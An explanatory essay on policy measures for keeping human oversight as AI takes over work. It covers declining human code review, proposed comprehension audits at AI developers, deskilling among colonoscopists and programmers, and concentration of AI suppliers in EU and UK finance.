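Programmers keep unusually detailed records of who checked what. On GitHub, a website where open-source projects share their code, a programmer proposes a change, colleagues can approve it or comment on individual lines, and somebody merges it into the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, by Ronald Bodkin, Bahrad Sokhansanj and Gillian Hadfield, analyses these records for 2,135 code collections from 224 organisations that work on AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 merged changes per quarter. It compares the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents wrote much code, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

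They counted a change as reviewed if at least one person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks. As a rough measure of attention, they divided the number of comments people left on particular lines of the reviewed changes by the number of lines changed. They identified AI-assisted changes by the traces some tools leave, such as an automatic "Generated with" note. Many tools leave none, so the 17% of changes they identified in spring 2026 is a minimum, and the group without detected AI must include some AI work.

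| Type of change | Reviewed by a person, early 2024 | Reviewed by a person, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI detected | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| AI detected | no such changes | 71% | no such changes | 1.44 |
| From high-volume accounts | about 50% | 20% | about 1.8 | 0.80 |

The high-volume accounts are the 42 that merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter, with or without AI. Among changes without detected AI from all other accounts, the share reviewed stayed near 80%, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early-2024 rate. The comment rate for AI-assisted changes was 36% of the early-2024 rate. The sample as a whole would always have met a rule requiring people to review at least 75% of changes without detected AI.

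The drop in comments is partly a result of longer changes. Among changes without detected AI, the average reviewed change grew from about 366 lines to about 603, while comments per change fell by only 24%, from 1.45 to 1.10. The average AI-assisted change had 772 lines and 1.11 comments, so in June 2026 reviewers left about one comment per change whether or not it showed traces of AI. Some of the additional lines may need little attention, since the count includes automatically generated files. But reviewers are probably reading less closely, because they comment less on 603 lines than they used to on 366.

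The result of a floor on reviews would also depend on which accounts and projects it covered. The share of merged changes from high-volume accounts grew from 5% to 15%. With these accounts included, the share of changes reviewed fell from 76% to 68%, so a 75% floor on all changes would have caught a decline, though mostly because of a few dozen accounts. In another sample of open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of the merged changes people had made with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.

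The share of changes reviewed fell sharply at one mid-sized software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was proposing 44 changes a month, up from 21. The firm's total number of changes tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so the average load per reviewer doubled.

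The share of changes that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, as the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. A required minimum for human review would have caught this decline, but the firm could have met it with little effort. People already approved about half of all changes without commenting, and they could have returned the share reviewed to 89% just by clicking "approve" on another fifth of changes.

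He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of proposed changes that the firm merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The measures miss outages, undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain, so He and colleagues could not rule out hidden harm. Someone who trusts AI reviewers could still conclude that the lost human reviews had contributed little. The firm was an unusually favourable case, with many new projects and no limit on spending for AI tools.

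None of these figures measures understanding. A reviewer may leave no comment because the change is clear or because they haven't read it. A program that nobody understands can run for years without trouble, so a low rate of reversals doesn't prove that anybody could repair it. Bodkin and colleagues use these figures only as hints about where to look, and propose questioning the people responsible.

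### How a comprehension audit works

A comprehension audit is an oral examination about finished work. Bodkin and colleagues designed it for the companies that develop the most capable AI. The auditors, preferably outsiders, would spend months at the company with access to its code, plans and experiments.

The auditors first select a contribution, a piece of work with a single purpose, such as a new training method or an experiment and its conclusions. It may consist of hundreds of changes, most of them written by AI. The people who directed the work and accepted the result answer for all of it. The auditors choose some contributions at random and others because they are important or show warning signs, such as a lot of new code with few comments. They then study the material without telling the team.

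The team gets short notice of a meeting that lasts about 90 minutes. Its members may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but not to analyse it or produce answers. The auditors ask what the work does, why the team built it that way and how it can fail, and they follow up on weak answers. Anyone who learned something only after finishing the work has to say so. The team needs a thorough understanding of the design, the code and the research process, and good familiarity with the results. Only one member needs to be able to answer for each important aspect. Nobody has to explain an AI model's behaviour beyond what the field knows.

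A fictional case that Bodkin and colleagues drafted with Claude illustrates the follow-up questions. A team has built software that tests many versions of a model and passes the highest-scoring one on to other teams. The team lead explains the design well and says that test runs that stop early don't count. When an auditor asks to see where the code excludes them, a colleague discovers that the code instead fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A run that stopped early could therefore have won, and nobody present knows whether one ever did. The team fails, although people had reviewed every change to the software.

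The possible grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A conditional pass sets a deadline for closing a gap in a less critical area. After a failure, the company must halt the release of every system that depends on the work, including internal releases, until the team has closed the gap and the auditors have confirmed it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and has to withdraw affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the halt stays in force during the appeal. If the meeting doesn't take place in time, the company must also halt releases until it does, so a team gains nothing by postponing. When the only person who understands an important system leaves, colleagues have about two months to learn it if they want to keep building on it.

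The pass mark makes concrete an earlier idea, the "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" proposed by Lin and colleagues (2026). This is the level of understanding below which human oversight is no longer meaningful. They want people tested regularly, without AI assistance, to check that they are still above it, and they want institutions to take corrective action if they aren't. Bodkin and colleagues endorse the principle but note that the proposal includes no procedure for AI companies and no audit that can stop work.

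### From single audits to a total

A regulator who wants to decide a total could use the share of contributions that fail. Auditors can examine only a sample, which is enough to discover that a problem exists. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail and the auditors pick n of them at random, then

chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 17 audits in a quarter, the chance of finding at least one failure is 99% if 25% of contributions would fail (f = 0.25), but 58% if only 5% would (f = 0.05).

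Estimating the share takes many more audits. If 4 of 17 contributions fail, the observed share is 24%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 50%, so a regulator could not tell whether a company had crossed a review trigger of 20%. Auditors would need a random sample of roughly 250 contributions to measure a share of about 20% to within five percentage points.

Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot that can be used to estimate how much work that would take. Two full-time auditors would conduct 22 audits in three months, using about 1,000 hours of their time and 150 hours of the company's, not counting the time to settle in. At about 45 auditor hours each, 250 audits would take some 11,000 hours, or six or seven people working for a year. A company that spends billions on computing could easily afford this. It would be harder to find people who understand the work well enough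 to ask good questions and don't already work for an AI company. Bodkin and colleagues expect the method to be hard to extend beyond the leading developers, so a hospital or a benefits agency would need something simpler.

### Cramming, conflicts of interest and the missing pilot

A team that expects an audit can cram for it. To limit this, the auditors give short notice, ask follow-up questions to expose rehearsed answers, and look for notes and decisions from when the team approved the work. A team that crams does understand its code better afterwards, but its grade no longer represents the many contributions that nobody audited. A company could also pay one person per project to study the AI's code in case of an audit. If that person was involved from the start, this would meet the rule and achieve much of its purpose.

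The auditors' independence is a bigger weakness. Outside auditors may rely on the company for fees or continued access, and internal auditors report to managers who want to release on time. Bodkin and colleagues suggest that companies should not choose their own auditors and that a separate board should supervise them. But there are only a few leading AI companies, so an auditor who offends one of them loses a large part of the market. OpenAI has matched Anthropic's promise of employee-like access for outside evaluators, but neither promise includes tests of what the staff understand.

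Audit results must not affect anyone's performance review, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. Bodkin and colleagues also hope that the prospect of an audit will make staff more careful with all their work. They cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more thoroughly. This effect may not hold when individuals face no consequences, though a halted release would still be unpleasant for the whole team.

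No company has yet tried a comprehension audit. Auditors in the proposed pilot could not halt anything. One aim is to see whether two auditors who grade separately agree at least 90% of the time, which is far from certain. In a second fictional case, an engineer gets a strange test result, repeats the test, reports only the second result and cannot justify leaving out the first. Bodkin and colleagues grade this as a pass because the engineer knows what remains unexplained and the audit measures understanding, not the quality of the science, though another auditor might well have failed him. If the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the questions were too easy.

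Other fields commonly examine people. Pilots and operators of American nuclear reactors must pass tests of knowledge and skill before they may work. Those tests cover machines that engineers understand well, whereas the people who build AI models can't fully explain how the models work. The tests for pilots also go further than a comprehension audit, because pilots must show that they can fly. Someone who can explain what an AI system did may still be unable to do the work without it.

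### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Few fields measure unaided skill as routinely as colonoscopy. The doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen, and researchers can use the detection rate to check whether doctors used to this help find adenomas less often without it.

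*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI system. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). This is a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

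The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because anything else that changed between the two periods it compares, such as the mix of patients, could have contributed. According to Reiss's *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*, the data run from September 2021 to March 2022, so the two periods also fell in different seasons. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

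A later trial in Norway found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres. This measure stands in for the adenoma rate and needs no laboratory test.

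| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their detection rate afterwards looks higher than at the start, but the difference almost disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. No change was statistically significant for the experienced doctors. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* takes a reassuring view of another study of colonoscopy with AI.

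The Polish and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss would fit both. Both studies express the change as an odds ratio, where 1 means no change and lower values mean fewer finds. The ratio is 0.69 in the Polish study (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) and 0.93 for the experienced Norwegian doctors (0.76 to 1.12). A ratio of about 0.8 lies within both intervals. For the Norwegians, it would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%.

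The two studies also tested different situations. The Polish doctors worked without AI while their centres still used it routinely, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it and then did dozens or hundreds of examinations unaided. If skill fades with AI use but returns within weeks of unaided practice, the Polish study would detect the loss and the Norwegian one might miss it. Neither had a comparison group of doctors who never used AI. The Norwegian trial also has little data on some beginners, three of whom did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

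### Learning a new skill with an assistant

The experienced doctors learned their skills before AI arrived. People who start now may never learn to work unaided, and a randomised experiment suggests how that could happen. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks using Trio, a set of programming tools that was new to them. The participants had up to 35 minutes and were told to work as fast as they could. Half could use an AI chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

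The group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on average, a fairly large difference (0.74 standard deviations) that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI users were only about two minutes faster, which was not statistically significant. Some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming, and Shen took part in a research programme there, so the result goes against the company's commercial interest.

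Scores seemed to depend more on how people used the assistant than on whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and distinguished six patterns of use. In three of them, participants let the AI write or repair the code without trying to understand it, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, participants asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions, and average scores ranged from 65% to 86%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cautions that these subgroups are too small to support conclusions on their own. For instance, only four people delegated everything. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

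If the pattern holds, two companies with the same share of AI-written code could differ greatly in how much their staff understand, depending on whether people ask the AI questions or just accept its output. Participants used one unfamiliar tool and took a quiz straight afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the gap would last or whether programmers lose skills they already have. More than half of them had at least seven years of coding experience. A novice who relied on AI from the first day might lose more, or might learn well from an assistant that explains patiently.

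### Whether people could take the work back

Weak unaided skills do little harm as long as the AI is available and works. Suppose the AI raises a hospital's detection rate by five percentage points, the gain the Norwegian team expected from earlier studies, while the doctors' unaided rate falls by six points, as in Poland. If the hospital uses AI in 95% of examinations, its overall rate still rises by about 4.5 points (0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 6). But if the supplier withdraws the system, the rate will be six points lower than before the hospital bought it. This loss of skill makes adoption harder to reverse.

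For a whole region or profession, the number of people who can work unaided may matter more than their average skill. Suppose a region has 100 doctors who can do colonoscopies well without AI, and each year five of them retire and are replaced by doctors who have only ever worked with it. If the region needs 60 doctors who can work unaided to keep the service going when the AI fails, it can go back to unaided work for the first eight years but not after that. The results with AI may be excellent throughout, so the hospitals' usual statistics would not show the decline. No hospital decides to give up the region's ability to work without AI, since each one only replaces the doctors who leave.

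A regulator could set a floor on this number, counting everyone who has recently passed a test taken without AI. The count would track the loss that the floor is meant to prevent, and independent examiners would make it fairly hard to game. The floor should probably cover only work that people might have to take back at short notice, because skills take time to maintain and many, such as long division for accountants, are not worth keeping.

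Aviation already requires this kind of practice. Section 121.423 of the US federal aviation regulations requires airlines to train their pilots to fly by hand, including in slow flight, during instrument departures and arrivals, and without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots must repeat the training regularly, and they do it in a simulator so that their mistakes don't endanger passengers.

Doctors have a harder time practising safely, because if a hospital switches off the AI for some patients, they may miss growths that it would have found. They could practise on recorded examinations, but this wouldn't teach them to handle the instrument. The Norwegian results offer some hope that short periods of unaided work are enough. A company could put a known fault into a copy of its software and ask a team of programmers to find it without AI. Hours of practice are easier to measure than skill,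 but people can practise as inattentively as they click "approve". Somebody would therefore still have to record whether the team found the fault.

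## Dependence on one AI provider

Provider concentration is how far the users in a sector depend on the same few suppliers of AI models or computing. Doctors who can work without AI matter most when the AI stops working, and if every hospital in a region uses the same supplier, they could all need those doctors on the same day. A rule could cap one supplier's share of a sector, or require a review when the share reaches a set level. Finance is a good sector in which to examine this idea because financial regulators already collect data on which firms depend on which suppliers.

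### How the EU finds its critical suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies. It also covers their suppliers of information and communications technology (ICT). RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* lists cloud computing, software, data analytics and network infrastructure among the services covered, so a bank that rents an AI model over the internet would normally have to treat the provider as an ICT supplier.

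Each financial firm keeps a register of its ICT contracts and files it with its regulator. For each contract, the register lists the supplier, the service and the business function that relies on it. If the function is critical or important, as payments are for a bank, the firm also lists the subcontractors that help provide the service, rates how hard the supplier would be to replace, and states whether it has a plan for leaving the supplier.

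The three European Supervisory Authorities (for banking, for insurance and pensions, and for securities markets) collect these registers and use them to decide which suppliers are critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). DORA sets four criteria for this decision, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025): how badly a large failure at the supplier would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are to the financial system, how far their critical functions depend on the supplier, directly or through subcontractors, and how hard the supplier would be to replace.

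In November 2025 the European Supervisory Authorities named 19 critical technology suppliers. They include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and the London Stock Exchange Group, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026). PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* adds Deutsche Telekom, Oracle and SAP. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. But Google builds its own AI models, and Amazon and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their clouds.

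One of the three authorities acts as Lead Overseer for each critical supplier and can demand information, inspect the supplier and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. If a supplier ignores the recommendations, national regulators can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using it.

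DORA does not limit how many firms may depend on one supplier. Designation works more like a review trigger, since supervision begins once enough firms depend on a supplier that is hard to replace. But the Lead Overseer reviews how well the supplier manages its risks, and nobody has to decide whether so many firms should depend on it.

### The British version

In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are "critical third parties". It usually acts on recommendations from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), but it can act without them, according to the Bank of England's *Critical Third Parties (CTPs)*. By law, it must consider how important the supplier's services are to essential financial activities, and the number and types of firms that use them.

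The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. On 17 November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). The second group is broader than the first and includes suppliers of investment software and payment services, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

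| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | Three European Supervisory Authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers named | 19 (as of July 2026) | 9 (as of November 2026) |
| Specialist AI developers among them | None | None |
| Main powers | Inspect, recommend changes, fine suppliers that don't cooperate | Set and enforce rules, gather information |
| Limit on a supplier's share | None | None |

The suppliers designated in Britain must run resilience tests, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict's *UK to regulate major cloud firms to boost financial system resilience*. Regulators supervise only the services the financial system depends on, so they don't oversee the rest of Amazon. The law doesn't limit how many suppliers can be designated, but the government expects the number to remain small.

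In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers that are critical to the financial sector. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* reports that the committee wanted this done before the end of the year. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that the committee welcomed the first four designations but said the government might later need to designate specific AI firms.

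Supervising cloud providers covers part of the risk from AI. If a bank uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, regulators can ask Amazon how quickly it would recover from a power failure. They have no such authority over Anthropic, and Amazon can't restore a model that Anthropic withdraws.

### What the surveys of AI suppliers count

The best British figures on AI suppliers come from a survey that the Bank of England and the FCA run every two years. The table compares the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) with the October 2026 results, which the law firm Lewis Silkin summarised in *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

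| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 75% | 86% |
| AI systems or uses that outside suppliers provide | 33% | 39% |
| Top three cloud suppliers' share | 73% | 79% |
| Top three model suppliers' share | 44% | 54% |

Firms depend more on outside suppliers for their more important AI systems. In 2026, outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered highly important. But the trend is uncertain because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys. Part of the ten-point rise for model suppliers could be due to the change in respondents. The detailed findings also generally come from only 105 firms, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026).

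The 2026 shares count relationships between firms and suppliers. Suppose a bank sends 98% of its AI work to one developer and tries out two others with the rest. Each developer accounts for a third of the bank's relationships. If every bank divided its work the same way among the same three developers, the survey would show three equal suppliers even though one of them did 98% of the banks' AI work.

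Other data seem to show falling concentration. At the world's largest banks, OpenAI's share of publicly disclosed AI uses fell from about half to a third in 18 months, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*. But the largest supplier's share can fall while the combined share of the top three rises. If the three leading suppliers go from 50%, 10% and 5% of a market to 33%, 25% and 15%, their combined share rises from 65% to 73%. That change would move the market further from breaching a cap on the largest supplier's share but closer to breaching a cap on the top three's combined share.

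In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulators, published indicators for monitoring AI. Some measure firms' reliance on outside suppliers and concentration among those suppliers. The board found that most authorities were at an early stage of this work and that inconsistent definitions made their figures hard to compare. In Britain, firms will have to report more about their suppliers from 2027, and a group that the Bank of England and the FCA set up is studying concentration among model providers, according to the Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

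### Ten vendors, one model

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares of all suppliers:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Squaring market shares gives large suppliers extra weight. Ten suppliers with 10% each score 10 × 10² = 1,000, while a single supplier with the whole market scores 100² = 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

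If all ten vendors resell the same AI model, the index is 1,000 for vendors and 10,000 for models. If six resell model A and four resell model B, the index for models is 60² + 40² = 5,200. If both models run on one company's cloud, the index for clouds is 10,000. A law that set a limit of 1,800 would have to specify whether the limit applied to vendors, models or clouds.

Based on the published figures for finance, the index could be anywhere from just under 1,000 to about 2,900. The top three model suppliers have 54% of relationships. The index is lowest if they have 18% each and many tiny suppliers share the rest, and highest if the largest has nearly 54% and every other supplier has almost nothing. The cloud figure is more informative, because three suppliers with 79% between them produce an index of at least 2,080 however they divide it.

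Surveys that let firms name several suppliers don't provide the market shares needed to calculate a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found that 76% of the financial companies it surveyed used OpenAI's models, 57% Google's, 35% Anthropic's and 15% DeepSeek's. These figures add up to 183% because many companies use more than one supplier. The sum of their squares is 10,475, which is above the HHI's maximum of 10,000. To calculate an HHI, a regulator would need each supplier's share of something that adds up to 100%, such as spending or requests.

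Subcontracting makes even good data misleading. Suppose a bank buys a complaints chatbot, a fraud filter and a document search tool from three vendors, and all three send their text to the same model. Using three vendors hasn't spread the bank's risk, because all three products depend on that model. DORA covers indirect dependence, but a firm has to list subcontractors only for functions it classifies as critical or important, and it may sincerely decide that complaints don't qualify. A vendor can also switch to another model without changing the product's name. In the 2026 British survey, only 24% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for AI from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built.

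A vendor can try to hide its supplier by presenting a lightly adapted version of someone else's model as its own. If it pays the developer for each request, an auditor can find the payments in its accounts. There may be no payments to find if the vendor runs its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

If ten vendors run the same open-weight model on ten separate sets of computers, a power failure at one leaves the other nine working, but all ten can make the same mistake. The regulator should therefore count dependence by who runs the model when the concern is loss of service, and by which model they run when the concern is shared mistakes.

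### Three ways to lose a supplier

A cap on provider concentration is meant to limit how many users fail together, most obviously by losing the same service. On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that manages internet addresses for one of Amazon's databases disrupted services around the world for most of the day. Customers of several British banks, including Lloyds and Halifax, had trouble using their accounts. The fault began in one group of data centres in Virginia, and it also affected companies that used Amazon only through another supplier.

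Provider concentration is a reasonably good measure of exposure to this kind of failure. If half as many banks had depended on that group of data centres, roughly half as many would have had trouble. But Amazon's total share would be a poor measure, because customers of its other data centres were less exposed.

OpenAI's break with Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among models from several developers, was a commercial decision. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of the company behind Cursor, according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models*. SpaceX's owner, Elon Musk, had been in a long legal fight with OpenAI. On 28 August, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to end its contract with Cursor. It proposed 12 November as the last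 day, the longest notice the contract allowed, and withheld future models from Cursor in the meantime. OpenAI argued that it could not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms of service.

Cursor co-founder Michael Truell said that OpenAI's models served about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Users could connect their own OpenAI accounts, but this doesn't work for autocomplete or background agents, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November*. Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

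Cursor was well placed because it already offered alternatives to OpenAI. A figure for the whole sector would not have shown Cursor's low dependence, because OpenAI could have had 5% of the market for programming tools and still supplied everything one company needed.

The third loss had a legal cause. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models went offline in June 2026 after the US government imposed export controls, according to *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* (Mueller, 2026). A second data centre, or access to the same model through a second cloud, would have helped a customer little because the restriction applied to the model.

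A cap on each developer's share might not have helped much either. The three model suppliers that financial companies in the Cambridge survey used most are all American. If a law limited each of them to a third of the British market, an order against one would affect at most a third of the market, but an order covering advanced American models in general could affect all of it. For this risk, American developers count as a single supplier because the US government can restrict them together, and the HHI by country would be close to 10,000. A British plan for AI in finance, published in July, calls for more diverse supply and more domestic capability, according to the law firm CMS.

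### How long it takes to switch

The harm from losing a supplier also depends on how quickly its customers can replace it. A crude measure is

lost firm-days = firms affected × days until each has the service back

A sector with a higher Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which measures market concentration, can lose less when a supplier closes. In a hypothetical sector of 100 firms, two suppliers share the market 60 to 40, and every firm can switch to the other within an hour. The HHI is 5,200, but if the larger supplier closes for good, the loss is 60 firms × 1/24 of a day, or 2.5 firm-days. In a second sector of 100 firms, ten suppliers have ten customers each, and switching takes six months. The HHI is only 1,000, but if one supplier closes, the loss is 10 firms × 180 days, or 1,800 firm-days.

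Six months is a realistic estimate of the time needed to replace AI that is deeply embedded in an organisation. In early 2026 the US Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. The department gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). According to Armstrong's *The US just blacklisted an AI company. Is yours next?*, the defence contractor Palantir, which had built Claude into classified operations, had to find and integrate a replacement in the same time. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, which would leave an organisation that needs six months to switch without the service for more than three months.

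Losing a supplier harms a firm less if the firm has practised switching away from it. In the 2026 survey, firms described many of their cloud relationships as both highly critical and difficult to replace, but only a minority had tested an exit plan. The FCA now expects firms to keep fallback options and to understand their reliance on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*.

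A regulator could measure time to switch directly by telling a firm to move a service to its backup and timing the move. Firms could make the result look better by testing on a quiet Sunday with a small part of their traffic, so the regulator would have to choose the day and the share of traffic.

Even an honestly run test of a single firm overstates how well a whole sector could cope. In the concentrated sector above, each of the 60 firms can switch within an hour if it moves alone. If all 60 move at once, the remaining supplier has to serve 100 firms instead of 40, two and a half times its usual load. Few AI suppliers are likely to keep that much expensive computing power idle. Testing many firms together would show the problem, and so would asking each supplier how many extra customers it could take in a day. A supplier's share matters again here, because the larger the supplier that fails,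 the more spare capacity the others need.

### When everybody makes the same mistake

Users can also fail together while the service is running normally. In a 2021 paper on algorithmic monoculture, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that firms can each have good reason to adopt a more accurate algorithm and still make worse decisions overall once they all use it.

A small example reproduces the result. Two good candidates and one bad one apply to two firms, and each firm hires one person. The firms choose in random order, and the second hires whichever remaining candidate it ranks higher. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own interviewers or with an algorithm available to both. The algorithm is more accurate, because it ranks the bad candidate first much less often than the interviewers do and last equally often.

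| Rank given to the bad candidate | Interviewers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 45% |
| Last | 50% | 50% |

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two names on the same list. One of them therefore gets the bad candidate whenever he isn't last, which is 50% of the time.

If each firm has its own interviewers, who make independent mistakes, the first firm hires the bad candidate 20% of the time. In the other 80% of cases, the second firm chooses between him and one good candidate. Its interviewers prefer the bad one 35% of the time (always when they rank him first, and in half the cases when they rank him second). That adds 0.8 × 35% = 28%, for a total of 48%. The less accurate method leads to slightly fewer bad hires because the second firm's interviewers judge the candidates independently of the first's.

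Neither firm has a reason to go back to interviewers, because the algorithm lowers its own risk of a bad hire whichever method its rival uses. The risk is 25% instead of about 27% if the rival uses the algorithm, and 13.5% instead of 24% if the rival uses interviewers. The adoption decisions have the same structure as the travellers' choices at Ithaca. The difference in this example is small, and with other numbers the algorithm would improve the total as well. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the loss is possible, but data are needed to determine how often it occurs.

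A cap on one provider's share would help with this problem if different providers' models made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether they do, using more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four possible answers, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time.

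Models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors, which supports some form of diversification. But more accurate models also made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, and the paper concludes that models' errors are converging as the models improve. The models it tested are now more than a year old, so if the pattern has continued, the errors of today's leading models may be more alike.

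The 60% figure doesn't apply directly to lending or hiring. A lender's model can be wrong about a creditworthy applicant in only one way, by rejecting her, so two models that are both wrong about her always agree. The relevant measure is how often both models are wrong about the same person.

Suppose every lender's model wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants. If all lenders use one model, 1,000 of every 10,000 such applicants can't get a loan anywhere. If lenders use four models that make independent mistakes, only about one applicant in 10,000 is rejected by all four. But if half of each model's mistakes come from a shared flaw, perhaps because the models were trained on similar data, all four still reject about 500. In that case, a rule that replaced one supplier with four would only halve the harm, though the regulator may have expected the rule to nearly eliminate it.

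The same problem weakens the common safeguard of having one company's model check another's work. A bank that does this gets less protection than it might expect from using two companies, because the second model is likely to miss some of the first one's errors.

Regulators could measure shared mistakes without calculating market shares. They could run 10,000 old loan applications with known outcomes through every model that lenders use and count how many people who repaid would be rejected by all of them. Lenders might tune their models to the test cases, so regulators would need to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly. The test would also leave out applicants whom earlier lenders turned away, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Even so, it would measure the harm more directly than a market concentration index such as the HHI, and it would work whether the models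 came from one company or several.

### Whether fewer suppliers might be safer

A few large suppliers may be more reliable than many small ones. They can afford better security staff and spare data centres, and regulators can examine nine companies more thoroughly than 900. Breaking up the market could increase the number of failures while making each one smaller.

Suppose 100 banks use one supplier that fails one day a year. Together they lose 100 bank-days of service a year. If they instead split evenly among ten suppliers that each fail five days a year, they lose 10 suppliers × 10 banks × 5 days = 500 bank-days. By this total, the single supplier is five times better.

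For payments, however, the harm depends on how many banks are down at once, so the total is the wrong measure. When ten banks are down, most people can pay with another card or borrow from a friend, but nobody can when all 100 are down. With the single supplier, all 100 lose service together every year, whereas with the ten weaker suppliers, half or more would lose service on the same day less than once in 20,000 years, provided the suppliers fail independently. Concentration is more acceptable for an inconvenience such as a slow chatbot, because the total harm is just the sum of the harm at each bank.

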